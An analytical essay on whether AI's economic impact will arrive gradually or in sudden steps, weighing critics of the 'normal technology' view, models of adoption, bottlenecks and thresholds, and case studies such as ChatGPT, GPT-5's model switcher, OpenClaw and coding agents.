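Steve Newman, who writes about AI's future, likes much of the normal-technology view, which he says history supports. In *Lab vs. Life* (2025), he reduces the view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like past technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI and won't neglect safety for speed.

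Adoption and institutions could both fail to smooth the curve. Newman notes that a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt itself to the job, much as Aschenbrenner expected. Firms might also find AI so useful that they push through the obstacles, or a few might ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, and take customers from the rest.

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, makes the point about early adopters more forcefully in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its systems and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion on a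 treatment plan can just ask for it. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

The guide cites a very different figure for doctors. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Alexander's study dates from about the same time, so the two must have differed in who was surveyed or what counted as use. Neither figure measures how often doctors consulted a chatbot or whether patients did better.

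Alexander is right that individuals can get around institutions, and this weakens any argument that relies on hospitals' purchasing rules. But a doctor who checks treatment plans with ChatGPT may make fewer mistakes without seeing any more patients. Such workarounds speed up use, but a large rise in output may still require the institution to change. Aggressive adopters can force that change only where they can take business from slower rivals. A software start-up can do this quickly, but a hospital can't do it without a licence.

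He also disputes that learning has a fixed speed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, he argues, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars can't be a necessary minimum, and future models may need far less data than current ones. This is a good objection to using the history of self-driving cars as a forecast, but it doesn't show how soon models will learn that efficiently or how long regulators would then take to trust them.

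### Could any outcome count against the thesis?

The guide makes the thesis hard to refute by reducing it to the claim that a long causal chain connects AI's capabilities to its effects on society, with many points at which people can intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a very weak claim" and accept that many readers find it almost tautological. Even if AI transformed the economy in a year, it would presumably do so through products, users and firms, so the chain would still exist.

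Other critics object to the word "normal". In the Asterisk debate, Narayanan agreed that the world was heading towards companies whose human bosses leave major decisions to AI, though he expected this to take decades. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a technology capable of that is hardly normal. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts that diffusion may be slow but argues that this is a fact about institutions, and that a slow change can still be unlike any before it. Both objections to the label are fair, but neither contradicts the forecast of a gradual rise.

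Narayanan and Kapoor reply that worldviews often seem obvious to the people who hold them, and that they stated theirs because others reject it. Narayanan also told Cotra that a worldview can be tested with a collection of indicators and some human judgment, rather than a single yes-or-no question. He and Kapoor are developing their agent leaderboard, HAL, to detect when agents become capable enough to transform a field. They say that reaching such thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely.

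Their claim that change will take decades is easier to test than the causal chain. The claim would be wrong if large, regulated firms reorganised around AI within two or three years and their output rose sharply. But they describe their view as partly a prescription, so if governments dropped safety rules and AI then spread quickly, they could say that society had ignored their advice. A fair test would have to record which rules changed as well as how fast AI spread.

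### If AI improves AI

Alexander disagrees with them most about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. He and his colleagues expected this to begin within two to ten years. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so the usual barriers to adoption barely apply to them. The resulting systems could help remove barriers elsewhere, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

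Alexander says growth in his group's model is continuous, though it becomes extremely steep. He compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Both sides therefore expect a continuous curve if it is measured often enough, but they disagree about whether the steep part lasts months or decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would remove the main obstacles, because a model can't get past a legal restriction or a missing source of data by improving its own design. But in *AGI is not a milestone* they concede that they could be wrong about the limits on AI research, in which case unbounded speedups might bring "some discontinuities in impact", even if widespread diffusion was slower. In a footnote in the guide, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

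The concession is in tension with their claim that the argument holds however fast methods improve. They don't say where the discontinuities would occur, but the most likely places are those with few outside limits, such as AI research and crime. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Cotra had made a similar distinction in the debate. She said that replacing the last human job would have to wait for the most conservative employers, but she was worried about where the first explosive consequences would appear.

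Her main fear was that companies would use AI mostly to speed up their own research, so outsiders would see little until the results arrived together. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected companies to need what they learn from deployment. She asked what he would think if AI systems inside these companies were rapidly taking on the work of team leaders, handling purchasing and moving large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and substantially change his views. Claude Tag's large share of one Anthropic team's pull requests is a step in that direction, but it concerns code, where people can still inspect each change before accepting it.

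## When a sudden release produces a sudden rise in output, and what each view predicts

The two sides disagree more about how much output rises when a product reaches its users than about how quickly it can reach them. Part of this disagreement is arithmetic, since a few assumptions about adoption, bottlenecks and thresholds let us calculate when a sudden release would produce a sudden rise in output. Numbers below without a named source are illustrative.

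### How fast adoption has to be

Suppose a product raises a firm's output by 20% on the day the firm adopts it, and that the share of firms using it follows a logistic curve:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Half the firms have adopted by the date $t_0$, and $k$ sets the speed of adoption. $T$, the number of years adoption takes to go from 10% to 90%, is easier to interpret than $k$. The share of firms that have adopted is 10% when $e^{-k(t-t_0)} = 9$ and 90% when $e^{-k(t-t_0)} = 1/9$, so $T = 2\ln 9/k$, or about $4.4/k$. The curve is steepest at the halfway point, with a slope of $k/4$, or about $1.1/T$. Multiplying this slope by the 20% gain gives a peak growth rate of about $0.22/T$ a year.

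| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Peak growth (points a year) | Time in which adoption goes from 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 5 years |
| 2 | 11 | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 44 | 3 months |

A point is 1% of the sector's output before the product existed. Output ends up 20% higher in every row, and half of that gain comes during the period in the last column. If adoption takes six months, the sector gains about 10 points in a single quarter, which almost anyone would call a step. If adoption takes ten years, the same gain takes five years.

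The assumption that firms gain the full 20% on the first day matters a lot. If each firm's gain instead builds up evenly over two years, while staff learn to use the product and managers change procedures, the sector can grow by at most 10 points a year, or 2.5 points in its best quarter, even if adoption takes only six months. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion, since use of the product jumps but output rises only as fast as staff and managers adapt.

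The effect on the whole economy also depends on the sector's size. If the sector makes up 5% of the economy, the product eventually adds 1% to total output. If adoption takes six months and the gains are immediate, it adds half a point in the best quarter. National growth often varies that much between quarters for unrelated reasons, so a real step in one sector might not be visible in the national figures. Total output would jump by 5 points in a quarter only if products like this reached half the economy at the same time.

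Suppose that one such product appears every year, each in a different sector of the same size. Growth from these products averages one point a year, however fast firms adopt them. If adoption takes two years, adoption of successive products overlaps so much that growth stays close to that average. If it takes six months, growth over the four quarters of the year is roughly 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 points. Smaller products launched every month would remove even that variation. Total output can therefore grow steadily while each sector changes abruptly, provided that launches are close together and no product is much bigger than the rest.

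A single logistic curve also leaves out one way that jumps could grow over time. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), a stress test of what rapid AI adoption could do to the economy, separates the share of tasks that AI can do from the fraction of those tasks that firms have automated. Multiplying the two gives the share of all tasks that AI does. If a new model raises the share of tasks AI can do from 20% to 30%, the share it does rises at once by only half a percentage point when firms have automated 5% of what is possible, but by six points when they have automated 60%.

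This calculation assumes that firms extend AI to the new tasks as readily as they did to the old ones. That is plausible when a better model is added to a coding tool that programmers already use, but less plausible when the new tasks belong to another department. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to assume that later releases will have effects as small as those of the early ones.

### Bottlenecks

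How much an adopter gains depends on the work that AI doesn't do. Economists often represent this with a constant-elasticity production function. If $A$ is the amount of AI work and $H$ the amount of human work, and the two have equal weight, output is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for software, where they find that interactive agents raised the number of lines of code 8.4-fold. An elasticity of 0.25 makes $\rho$ equal to −3. If human work stays at 1, then

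$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}(8.4)^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right]^{-1/3} \approx (0.5008)^{-1/3} \approx 1.259.$$

Since $8.4^{-3}$ is only about 0.0017, the AI term is close to zero. With unlimited AI work it is zero, and output is $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.260. So an 8.4-fold rise in AI work raises output by about 26%, and an infinite rise adds less than 0.1 percentage points more. Just doubling AI work raises output by 21%, so most of the gain comes early.

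| Elasticity of substitution | Output gain if AI work doubles | If it rises 8.4-fold | If it is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 79% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | 190% | No limit |

The result also depends on the equal weights. If AI work had a weight of 0.9, unlimited AI work would more than double output even at an elasticity of 0.25. In general, if AI work has weight $\theta$ and the elasticity $\sigma$ is below 1, unlimited AI work multiplies output by $(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$.

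Most products pass through several human stages. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each stage combines the work so far with new effort, so the gain shrinks at each stage. If two more stages like the one above follow, the 26% gain falls to 10% and then to less than 5%. When the inputs are hard to substitute for each other, the first human stage absorbs most of the gain. A tool used near the end of the process can therefore raise output more than a much more impressive tool used near the beginning.

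Bottlenecks can also set up a later jump. Suppose AI work has already risen 8.4-fold, and then a new tool lets people check twice as much of it. Output nearly doubles, from 1.26 to 2.51. If the same tool had arrived before AI work increased, it would have raised output by only 21%. So the largest jump in finished output might follow a reviewing tool that attracts far less attention than the coding agent did and requires only a modest improvement in AI.

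The 26% figure holds human effort fixed, which is reasonable for the first few weeks. After that, people can shift time from writing code to other work. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an online model of AI researchers' work, includes this shift. Assuming an eightfold rise in code, it gets a total gain of about 2.8-fold for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. A similar calculation with an elasticity of 0.25, and with researchers originally spending half their time on code, gives about 2.5-fold.

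That is very far from 26%, but it assumes that people can move freely between the two kinds of work. At an elasticity of 0.25, it also implies that people now produce about 270 times as much code per hour, because they would have moved almost all of their time to other work while still producing eight times as much code, which is hard to believe. The true gain probably starts near the lower figure and rises as people change what they do, but it can't rise far if the scarce input is a regulator's approval or a customer's attention. The result would be a jump in code followed by a change of slope in finished software.

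Economists disagree about whether bottlenecks would hold back the whole economy in this way. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, contrasts two models. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but human labour, which improves slowly, still limits growth. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can become explosive despite the bottlenecks if automation reaches new tasks fast enough.

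In the formula above, growth depends on how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. If AI work is unlimited wherever AI can do the task, and people put a fixed effort into each remaining task, then with an elasticity of 0.25, output rises by 26% every time that share halves. Growth is about 2.3% a year if each halving takes ten years, and 26% if it takes one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research and finds that if the human-only share shrinks too slowly, those tasks eventually determine the pace of progress. On either account, improving AI at tasks it already does will not produce a jump in total output.

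### Thresholds inside a firm

A firm may change abruptly even when AI improves gradually. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organisation that gives each task to whoever does it most cheaply, after adding a penalty for risk. AI takes over when

$$C_{\text{AI}} + \lambda R_{\text{AI}} < C_{\text{human}} + \lambda R_{\text{human}}.$$

Here $C$ is the cost of doing the task, $R$ is the risk, and $\lambda$ is the organisation's sensitivity to risk. For AI, the risk includes mistakes, legal exposure and bad publicity. Suppose a person costs $40 a case with a risk penalty of $5, and AI costs $10 with a penalty of $40. The firm keeps the person, because $45 is less than $50. If a new product catches more mistakes and cuts AI's penalty to $30, AI's total falls to $40 and the firm switches, even if the underlying model hasn't changed.

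In Banerjee and Singh's model, the firm then hands over the whole task. If handing over one case saves $5, so does handing over the next, and the firm has no reason to stop halfway. They predict long periods of almost no adoption followed by rapid spread, rather than smooth S-curves. They also expect cascades, because each firm's share of the training cost falls as more firms deploy the same system, which brings further firms over their thresholds.

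This result is weaker than it first seems, because the abruptness comes from assuming that costs are linear. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that nonlinear costs or additional constraints could make substitution gradual. Ordinary differences between cases could do the same. Suppose AI's risk penalty ranges evenly from $10 for the easiest cases to $70 for the hardest. The firm would already give AI 42% of its cases, and a product that cut every penalty by a quarter would raise this to 61%. That is a noticeable jump, but much smaller than a switch from none to all. The model also ignores the cost of switching, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern.

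*Organizing Intelligence* presents a model in which AI can displace workers either gradually or suddenly. The model distinguishes competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which determines how well a firm's output holds up as the firm grows. In one example, AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinators while its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually cuts its human specialists from 4.58 to zero. In another example, AI's skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve human specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

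The difference comes from the shape of a curve that plots the best achievable output per worker against the human share of the workforce. If the curve bulges upwards, firms that mix humans and AI do better than separate all-human and all-AI firms, and can replace people gradually. If it sags in the middle, the separate firms do better, so there is no intermediate stage, and all-human firms survive only until all-AI firms undercut them. Complementary skills tend to make the curve bulge. It can sag when the more productive type of worker also coordinates better, because hiring more of that type then raises both skill and the benefits of size.

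Better AI coordination can change the curve from bulging to sagging. Unemployment might then rise slowly at first and later spike suddenly. If this is right, several years of gradual change would not be good evidence that it will stay gradual, and the improvement that triggers the spike could be too small to show up on any benchmark.

The model describes what happens at each level of AI ability, but not how long firms take to close or new ones to grow. "Sudden" therefore means that a small improvement in AI has a large effect, though that effect could still take years. The paper presents its results as scenarios rather than forecasts, and one of its wage jumps appears only in the limit of an infinitely large market. It also cites an estimate implying that doubling a team of AI agents raises output by only about 40–60%, whereas output would double at the threshold where giant AI firms take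 over. The estimate leaves out the time that a larger team saves, so AI may be somewhat closer to the threshold than the estimate implies.

### When jumps survive aggregation

A sector's total output may rise gradually even if every firm's output jumps. Suppose a thousand firms of equal size each raise output by 20% overnight. If their jumps are spread evenly over ten years, the sector's output grows each year by 2% of its starting level, and its monthly figures show nothing unusual. If half of the firms jump in the same month, the sector's output rises by 10% of its starting level in that month.

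Whether a shared model leads many firms to adopt it at once depends on how widely their error thresholds vary. Suppose the error rates that firms will tolerate range from 10% down to 0.1%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A model that halves the error rate then brings in at most about 15% of firms, because a halving covers that share of the range. If tolerances run only from 10% to 2.5%, the same model can bring in half of them.

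Price cuts work the same way. A sudden halving of the price attracts firms that would pay the new price but not the old one, which could be most of a sector or almost none of it. If the price fell a little each month instead, the same firms would adopt one after another. Total adoption jumps when many firms' thresholds lie close together and a single change crosses them.

Firms may also automate because their rivals do, for fear of falling behind, which would bring their adoption dates closer together. In Chen's stress test, firms that replace workers reduce people's income and spending, which cuts other firms' profits and pushes them to automate as well. If AI's capability grows fast enough relative to the creation of new tasks for people, this loop becomes explosive and labour's share of income falls to zero in finite time. That outcome is hard to reconcile with Chen's own estimate that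 firms will end up automating only about half of all tasks. A milder version of the loop could still lead many firms to automate at around the same time.

Adding up output across firms smooths out sudden jumps much less when a few firms dominate. If one company produces 30% of a sector's output, a 20% jump in its output raises the sector's total by 6%. The giant AI firms described in *Organizing Intelligence* would remove most of the averaging that usually makes economic change look gradual.

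### A late surge that looks like a step

Output can also surge long after a product's release. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain this with the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to spend time and money on training, new procedures and reorganisation. These are investments, but the statistics mostly don't count them as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while the firm is investing and too high later, when it benefits from assets that nobody recorded.

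Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For three years, five of them only redesign the work around AI, so the firm produces 95 units a year. Then the new system starts, the five return to production, and each of the 100 workers produces 1.2 units a year. Measured output per worker first falls by 5%, then jumps by 26%, from 0.95 to 1.2, although the firm is only 20% more productive than at the start.

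AI companies release products so often that one will probably come out in the same month as a surge in a firm's output, and people may credit it for the surge. The firm's earlier spending is the best way to tell whether the J-curve or a product overhang explains the rise. On the J-curve, output rises after years of training and redesign, so the timing of each firm's surge depends on when it began that work. If a new product had released an overhang, output would rise even in firms that had not prepared. The waiting firms Aschenbrenner describes would show neither a dip nor any spending before the rise.

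### What each view predicts

On the step view, unused ability accumulates between the time a model can first do something in a good harness and the time a product lets people use it. A product that arrives after two years should therefore release more ability than one that arrives after two months. On the gradual view, the effect should depend mainly on how much firms have to change, however long the ability has gone unused.

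This comparison is biased against the step view, because abilities that nobody wants will go the longest without a product. A fair test would include only abilities for which people had already shown some demand, for example by building their own workarounds.

Most of the entries below follow from each side's arguments rather than from published forecasts.

| Measure | View | Timing after a release | Effect of a longer wait | Spread across firms | What would count against the view |
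|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Both | Same day | None | Everyone who can pay and has permission | Doesn't separate them |
| Use | Steps | Days to weeks | Bigger jump | Similar users jump together | Good products spread slowly despite clear demand |
| Use | Gradual | Years, except among people free to choose | Little | Wide, depending on rules and costs of change | Regulated firms adopt as fast as start-ups |
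| Task output | Steps | Weeks to months | Bigger jump | Narrow for similar work | Heavy use without more work done |
| Task output | Gradual | Months to years, as people learn | Little | Wide, even at equal use | Most users get the full gain within weeks |
| Finished output | Steps | Months, once tools reach the slowest stage | Bigger jump | Many firms rise after the same release | Tools reach the slowest stage, but output barely moves |
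| Finished output | Gradual | After firms reorganise | Little | Dates far apart | Large jumps in firms that changed nothing else |
| Productivity | Steps | Within about a year, with no dip | Bigger jump | Many firms within a few quarters | Gains come only after long reorganisation |
| Productivity | Gradual | Years, perhaps after a dip | Little | New firms first, old firms much later | Old firms gain quickly without that investment |
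| Jobs | Steps | Hiring changes within months | Bigger change | Same occupation, most firms, same time | Changes bear no relation to releases |
| Jobs | Gradual | Years, through hiring and changed duties | Little | Varies with rules and demand | An occupation shrinks sharply in most firms within a year |

The predictions about jobs are the hardest to check. Chen expects hiring freezes to come before other signs of displacement, and jobs that firms never advertise leave little evidence. Employment may also stay the same when output rises, as it would if each worker produced 20% more and customers bought 20% more.

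### Testing for a break

An event study lines up people or firms by the date of an event, such as adopting a tool, and compares them before and after with similar ones that did not adopt it. The two groups should follow similar trends beforehand, since otherwise the adopters may already have been diverging from the rest. The effect also has to last, because people often start using a tool when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues found a brief burst of activity even among programmers who adopted tools without AI.

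If a researcher lines up firms by the day each one adopted the product, a sharp rise is compatible with both views, because firms could jump at different times and total output could still rise smoothly. Lining them up by the product's release date instead shows whether they jump together. Banerjee and Singh suggest event studies of large cuts in the cost of AI, which would be a good test of whether thresholds bunch together in practice.

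A structural-break test looks for a change in a single series, such as a sector's monthly output. A simple version fits

$$y_t = a + bt + c\,D_t + d\,(t - \tau)D_t + e_t,$$

where $\tau$ is the suspected date of the break, $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 from then on, and $e_t$ is random variation. The coefficient $c$ measures a jump in the level, and $d$ a change of slope. With a year of data on each side and random monthly variation of 5%, a jump has to be about 8% before it stands out. If the analyst tries every possible date and keeps the one with the biggest break, chance alone will produce larger apparent jumps, so the test has to demand more. Because a fast S-curve can look like a break, the analyst should fit a logistic curve as well.

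None of these tests can show whether a jump came from a product if a new model came out on the same day. Suppose a team completes 20 tasks a week with the old model in the old product, 25 with only a new product, 30 with only a new model, and 60 with both. Of the 40 extra tasks, the product adds 5 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. The difference of 25 is a joint effect, which no statistical method can divide in a uniquely correct way. To measure how much a product can raise output by itself, an analyst needs cases in which the product changed and the model didn't. Cases in which the model changed inside an existing product are just as useful for comparison, although companies update their products so often that the product rarely stays exactly the same.

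## Whether past jumps came from the product or the model

If an overhang caused a past jump, the model must have come first, and people must have made little use of it for some task. Use then jumped when somebody released a new product that ran on the same model or a very similar one. The order can also be reversed. A product can be on sale for months and attract only patient users until it gets a better model. In that case, the better model caused the jump, and no existing ability was going unused.

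It is easiest to tell whether a jump came from the product or the model when only one of them changed, but companies often change both on the same day. Most of the available figures are also counts of users or bookmarks, which can help explain a jump in use but are weak evidence about output.

| Jump | Model | Product | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Comparable models from January 2022 | 30 November 2022 | 100 million users within two months |
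| GPT-5's model switcher | First "thinking" models in September 2024, GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Free users using reasoning on a given day: from under 1% to 7% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Begun 24 November 2025, popular from late January 2026 | Over 145,000 GitHub stars by early February 2026 |
| Coding agents | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Claude Code, 24 February 2025 | Claude Code's daily users doubled in a month in early 2026 |

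### ChatGPT

ChatGPT comes closest to a pure product release. OpenAI had offered models that follow instructions since January 2022, through a programming interface and a web page for testing prompts. It built ChatGPT on a model from a series that finished training early that year. Programmers therefore had access to something comparable for about ten months before ChatGPT's release, but far fewer people used it than later used ChatGPT.

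OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's model further for conversation, so it wasn't quite the same as the older models. ChatGPT was also free, whereas heavy users of the older models paid by the amount of text. Still, the extra training mostly made the model easier to talk to, which is the sort of change a product team makes. A slightly better model seems unlikely to explain why ChatGPT attracted 100 million people.

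The burst didn't last, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's count, the next 100 million users took about a year. Growth later recovered and then slowed again. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* puts the rise in monthly users between August and November 2025 at about 5%. OpenAI's leaders had hoped to pass a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but The Information reported 910 million in early 2026. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a figure of 1 billion that August.

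These counts mix monthly and weekly users, but roughly nine-tenths of today's users arrived after the first two months, while OpenAI repeatedly replaced the model. The overhang can explain the initial burst, but not the years of growth that followed. Some of that growth seems to have come from model changes. OpenAI's leaders told investors that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 sped up growth in 2026, according to The Information.

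### GPT-5's model switcher

Three days after OpenAI released GPT-5 with an automatic switcher, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave figures for the switcher's effect (quoted in Willison, 2025). The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, had risen from 7% to 24%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced the new model and the switcher together, so their effects can't be cleanly separated. Among free users, though, the switcher probably explains most of the rise, because it meant they no longer had to use the old menu. People who had ignored that menu for almost a year are unlikely to have learned to use it in three days.

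The figure for Plus subscribers is much harder to interpret. They were already more willing to choose a reasoning model by hand, and some must have done so in August because GPT-5 was new. OpenAI also changed their reasoning quota, cutting it sharply at first and later raising it to as many as 3,000 messages a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes*. No published figure separates the effects of these factors.

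*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* treats the switcher as proof that GPT-5 was a success as a product. Four months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 11 December 2025 announced the end of automatic switching for free users and for Go, the cheapest paid plan. These were most of the people who had the switcher. They could still select "Thinking" from a menu, which left them roughly where they had been before August.

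The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, gives two reasons for the rollback. Reasoning costs OpenAI more per question, and an unnamed source said the switcher had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because some answers took minutes. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat. It kept the switcher for Plus and Pro subscribers.

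If the source is right, many free users didn't want the ability that the switcher released, at least not if it meant a long wait. The case would then show a product raising use by changing a default, without much of an overhang behind it. But a company may also withdraw something that people value because it can't afford to give it away. The withdrawal could have served as the missing experiment if everything else had stayed the same, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the same day and doesn't seem to have published later figures for reasoning use. In August 2026 it gave free users a "Think" button, so they still choose whether to use reasoning.

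### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can sort email, manage a calendar, run scripts and browse the web. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started it as a weekend project. In late January 2026 it gained 25,000 stars on GitHub in one day, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Fortune (2026) reported more than 145,000 stars by early February and 2 million visitors in one week. By 15 February it had 196,000 stars and 600 people had contributed code, which Willison (2026) called "wild".

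A star is a bookmark and doesn't show that anyone installed the program. O'Reilly gives better evidence of use, reporting that security researchers found 135,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed on the open internet. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models and ranks the applications that let it publish their traffic. Its *App & Agent Rankings* put OpenClaw first in late March, with almost 5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in a week, 71% more than the week before. By early December it had slipped to ninth place in the daily ranking, according to OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*, but it was still handling trillions of tokens, so people had evidently found some lasting use for it.

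O'Reilly points out that none of OpenClaw's parts was new. It keeps its memory in plain text files, runs jobs on a schedule as computers have done for decades, and connects to messaging apps through interfaces anyone could use. An earlier agent, AutoGPT, gained GitHub stars just as quickly in April 2023, but it got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills, and people soon abandoned it. O'Reilly concludes that Steinberger combined familiar parts just as models became able to carry out plans with many steps. The general point holds, even though both models it names, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, came out after the January surge.

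Steinberger happened to make his first commit on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which remained the best model for a couple of months, according to *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026). So when OpenClaw took off in January, the best available model had hardly changed since November, while the product had improved and news of it had spread, which is the order of events the overhang argument requires.

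The overhang may have been only two months old. Its age depends on whether OpenClaw would have worked with the models of early 2025, and AutoGPT's failure only rules out those of 2023. Somebody could still test this by running the January version on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and a few older models, then counting how many errands each one finishes without help. If the older models did nearly as well, a useful product had been possible for a year or more before Steinberger built one. If they failed, he built it almost as soon as models were good enough.

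### Coding agents in November 2025

With coding agents, the product came first. Claude Code had been public for nine months when Opus 4.5 came out, and Anthropic's engineers had been using it for longer. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) says he hadn't made Claude Code his everyday tool because he had to correct it too often for it to save him time. With Opus 4.5, he found that it usually did the right thing, which it hadn't with earlier models. He noticed a similar change in OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.1 models.

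Other programmers had the same experience. Willison collects several accounts in *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software firm, found the earlier tools halting and clumsy, then began finishing side projects he had neglected for a decade. Max Woolf, until then a sceptic, called the new models an order of magnitude better than those released months before.

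Benchmarks show a less dramatic change. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% in November. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven weeks earlier, had scored 77.2%. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents' work in a terminal, where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 58.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8%. Willison's own explanation, in a post of 4 January (Willison, 2026), is that models sometimes improve incrementally in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder problems become solvable.

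A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a job takes a programmer an hour by hand, an agent needs 20 steps to do it, and a mistake in any step ruins the result. Giving instructions and checking the work takes 10 minutes, and repairing a failed attempt takes another 80. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the job 36% of the time, and the job takes an average of 61 minutes, about as long as doing it by hand. At 98% per step, the agent succeeds 67% of the time and the average falls to 37 minutes, so a gain of three percentage points per step makes the agent worth using.

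This is a threshold effect. Before November, the model didn't have much reliable coding ability for a new product to unlock, since programmers already had the product and found the model inadequate. Fast adoption of a good coding agent is therefore weak evidence for an overhang unless the agent itself is new.

Claude Code's large revenue by September 2025 suggests that many customers already found it good enough. The people who noticed a sudden change in November were those for whom it had fallen just short, because of the work they did or how much patience they had. They also needed time to notice the improvement. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Willison complained in the title of his post that new models were increasingly difficult to evaluate. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, adds that the Christmas break gave busy programmers a couple of weeks to try the tools. The break probably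 explains why so many people discovered the improvement at the same time, though it can't explain why the tools made fewer mistakes.

No comparable measurement supports these accounts. They come from enthusiasts, mostly writing weeks or months later, and their dates are slightly unreliable. Fowler puts GPT-5.2 in November, as does Willison's January post, but OpenAI released it on 11 December. Willison also admits he got carried away over the holidays. One of his projects was a slow, buggy version of the JavaScript programming language that nobody needed, and he has since quietly retired several others.

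### What a harness can do with the same model

It is hard to credit November's jump to the model alone, because the model had learned to use the product. OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 training their models on programming tasks whose results a computer can check, and Willison says the training helped most when the models worked inside Codex and Claude Code. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only in Codex and recommended it only for agentic coding there or in similar tools.

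One of that model's new abilities began as a harness feature. When a session grows too long for the model to read at once, Anthropic's Claude Code automatically summarises the earlier part. OpenAI trained Codex-Max to keep working when a session is shortened this way. If Claude Code and Codex hadn't existed, the November models would probably have been worse at this kind of work. An experiment that changes only the model therefore attributes some of the product's contribution to the model.

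Tests that run one model in several harnesses avoid this problem because the model's training stays the same. In these tests, the measured effect of the harness depends heavily on the starting point. In the 2024 comparison that Aschenbrenner used, GPT-4 started with almost no harness, and putting it inside Devin raised its score at least sevenfold. In *Harness-Bench*, where every model already had a harness, the choice of harness changed most models' scores by less than ten points.

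A model that can't open files or run programs fails at most repairs however good it is, so its first set of tools makes a very large difference. Once several products supply those tools, switching between them matters much less. The usual range in *Harness-Bench* is smaller than the 15 points that separated Codex-Max from Sonnet 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. The comparison is rough, because the two tests have different tasks and Terminal-Bench scores also depend partly on the harness, but it suggests that a better harness of a familiar kind raises scores by about as much as a few months of model progress.

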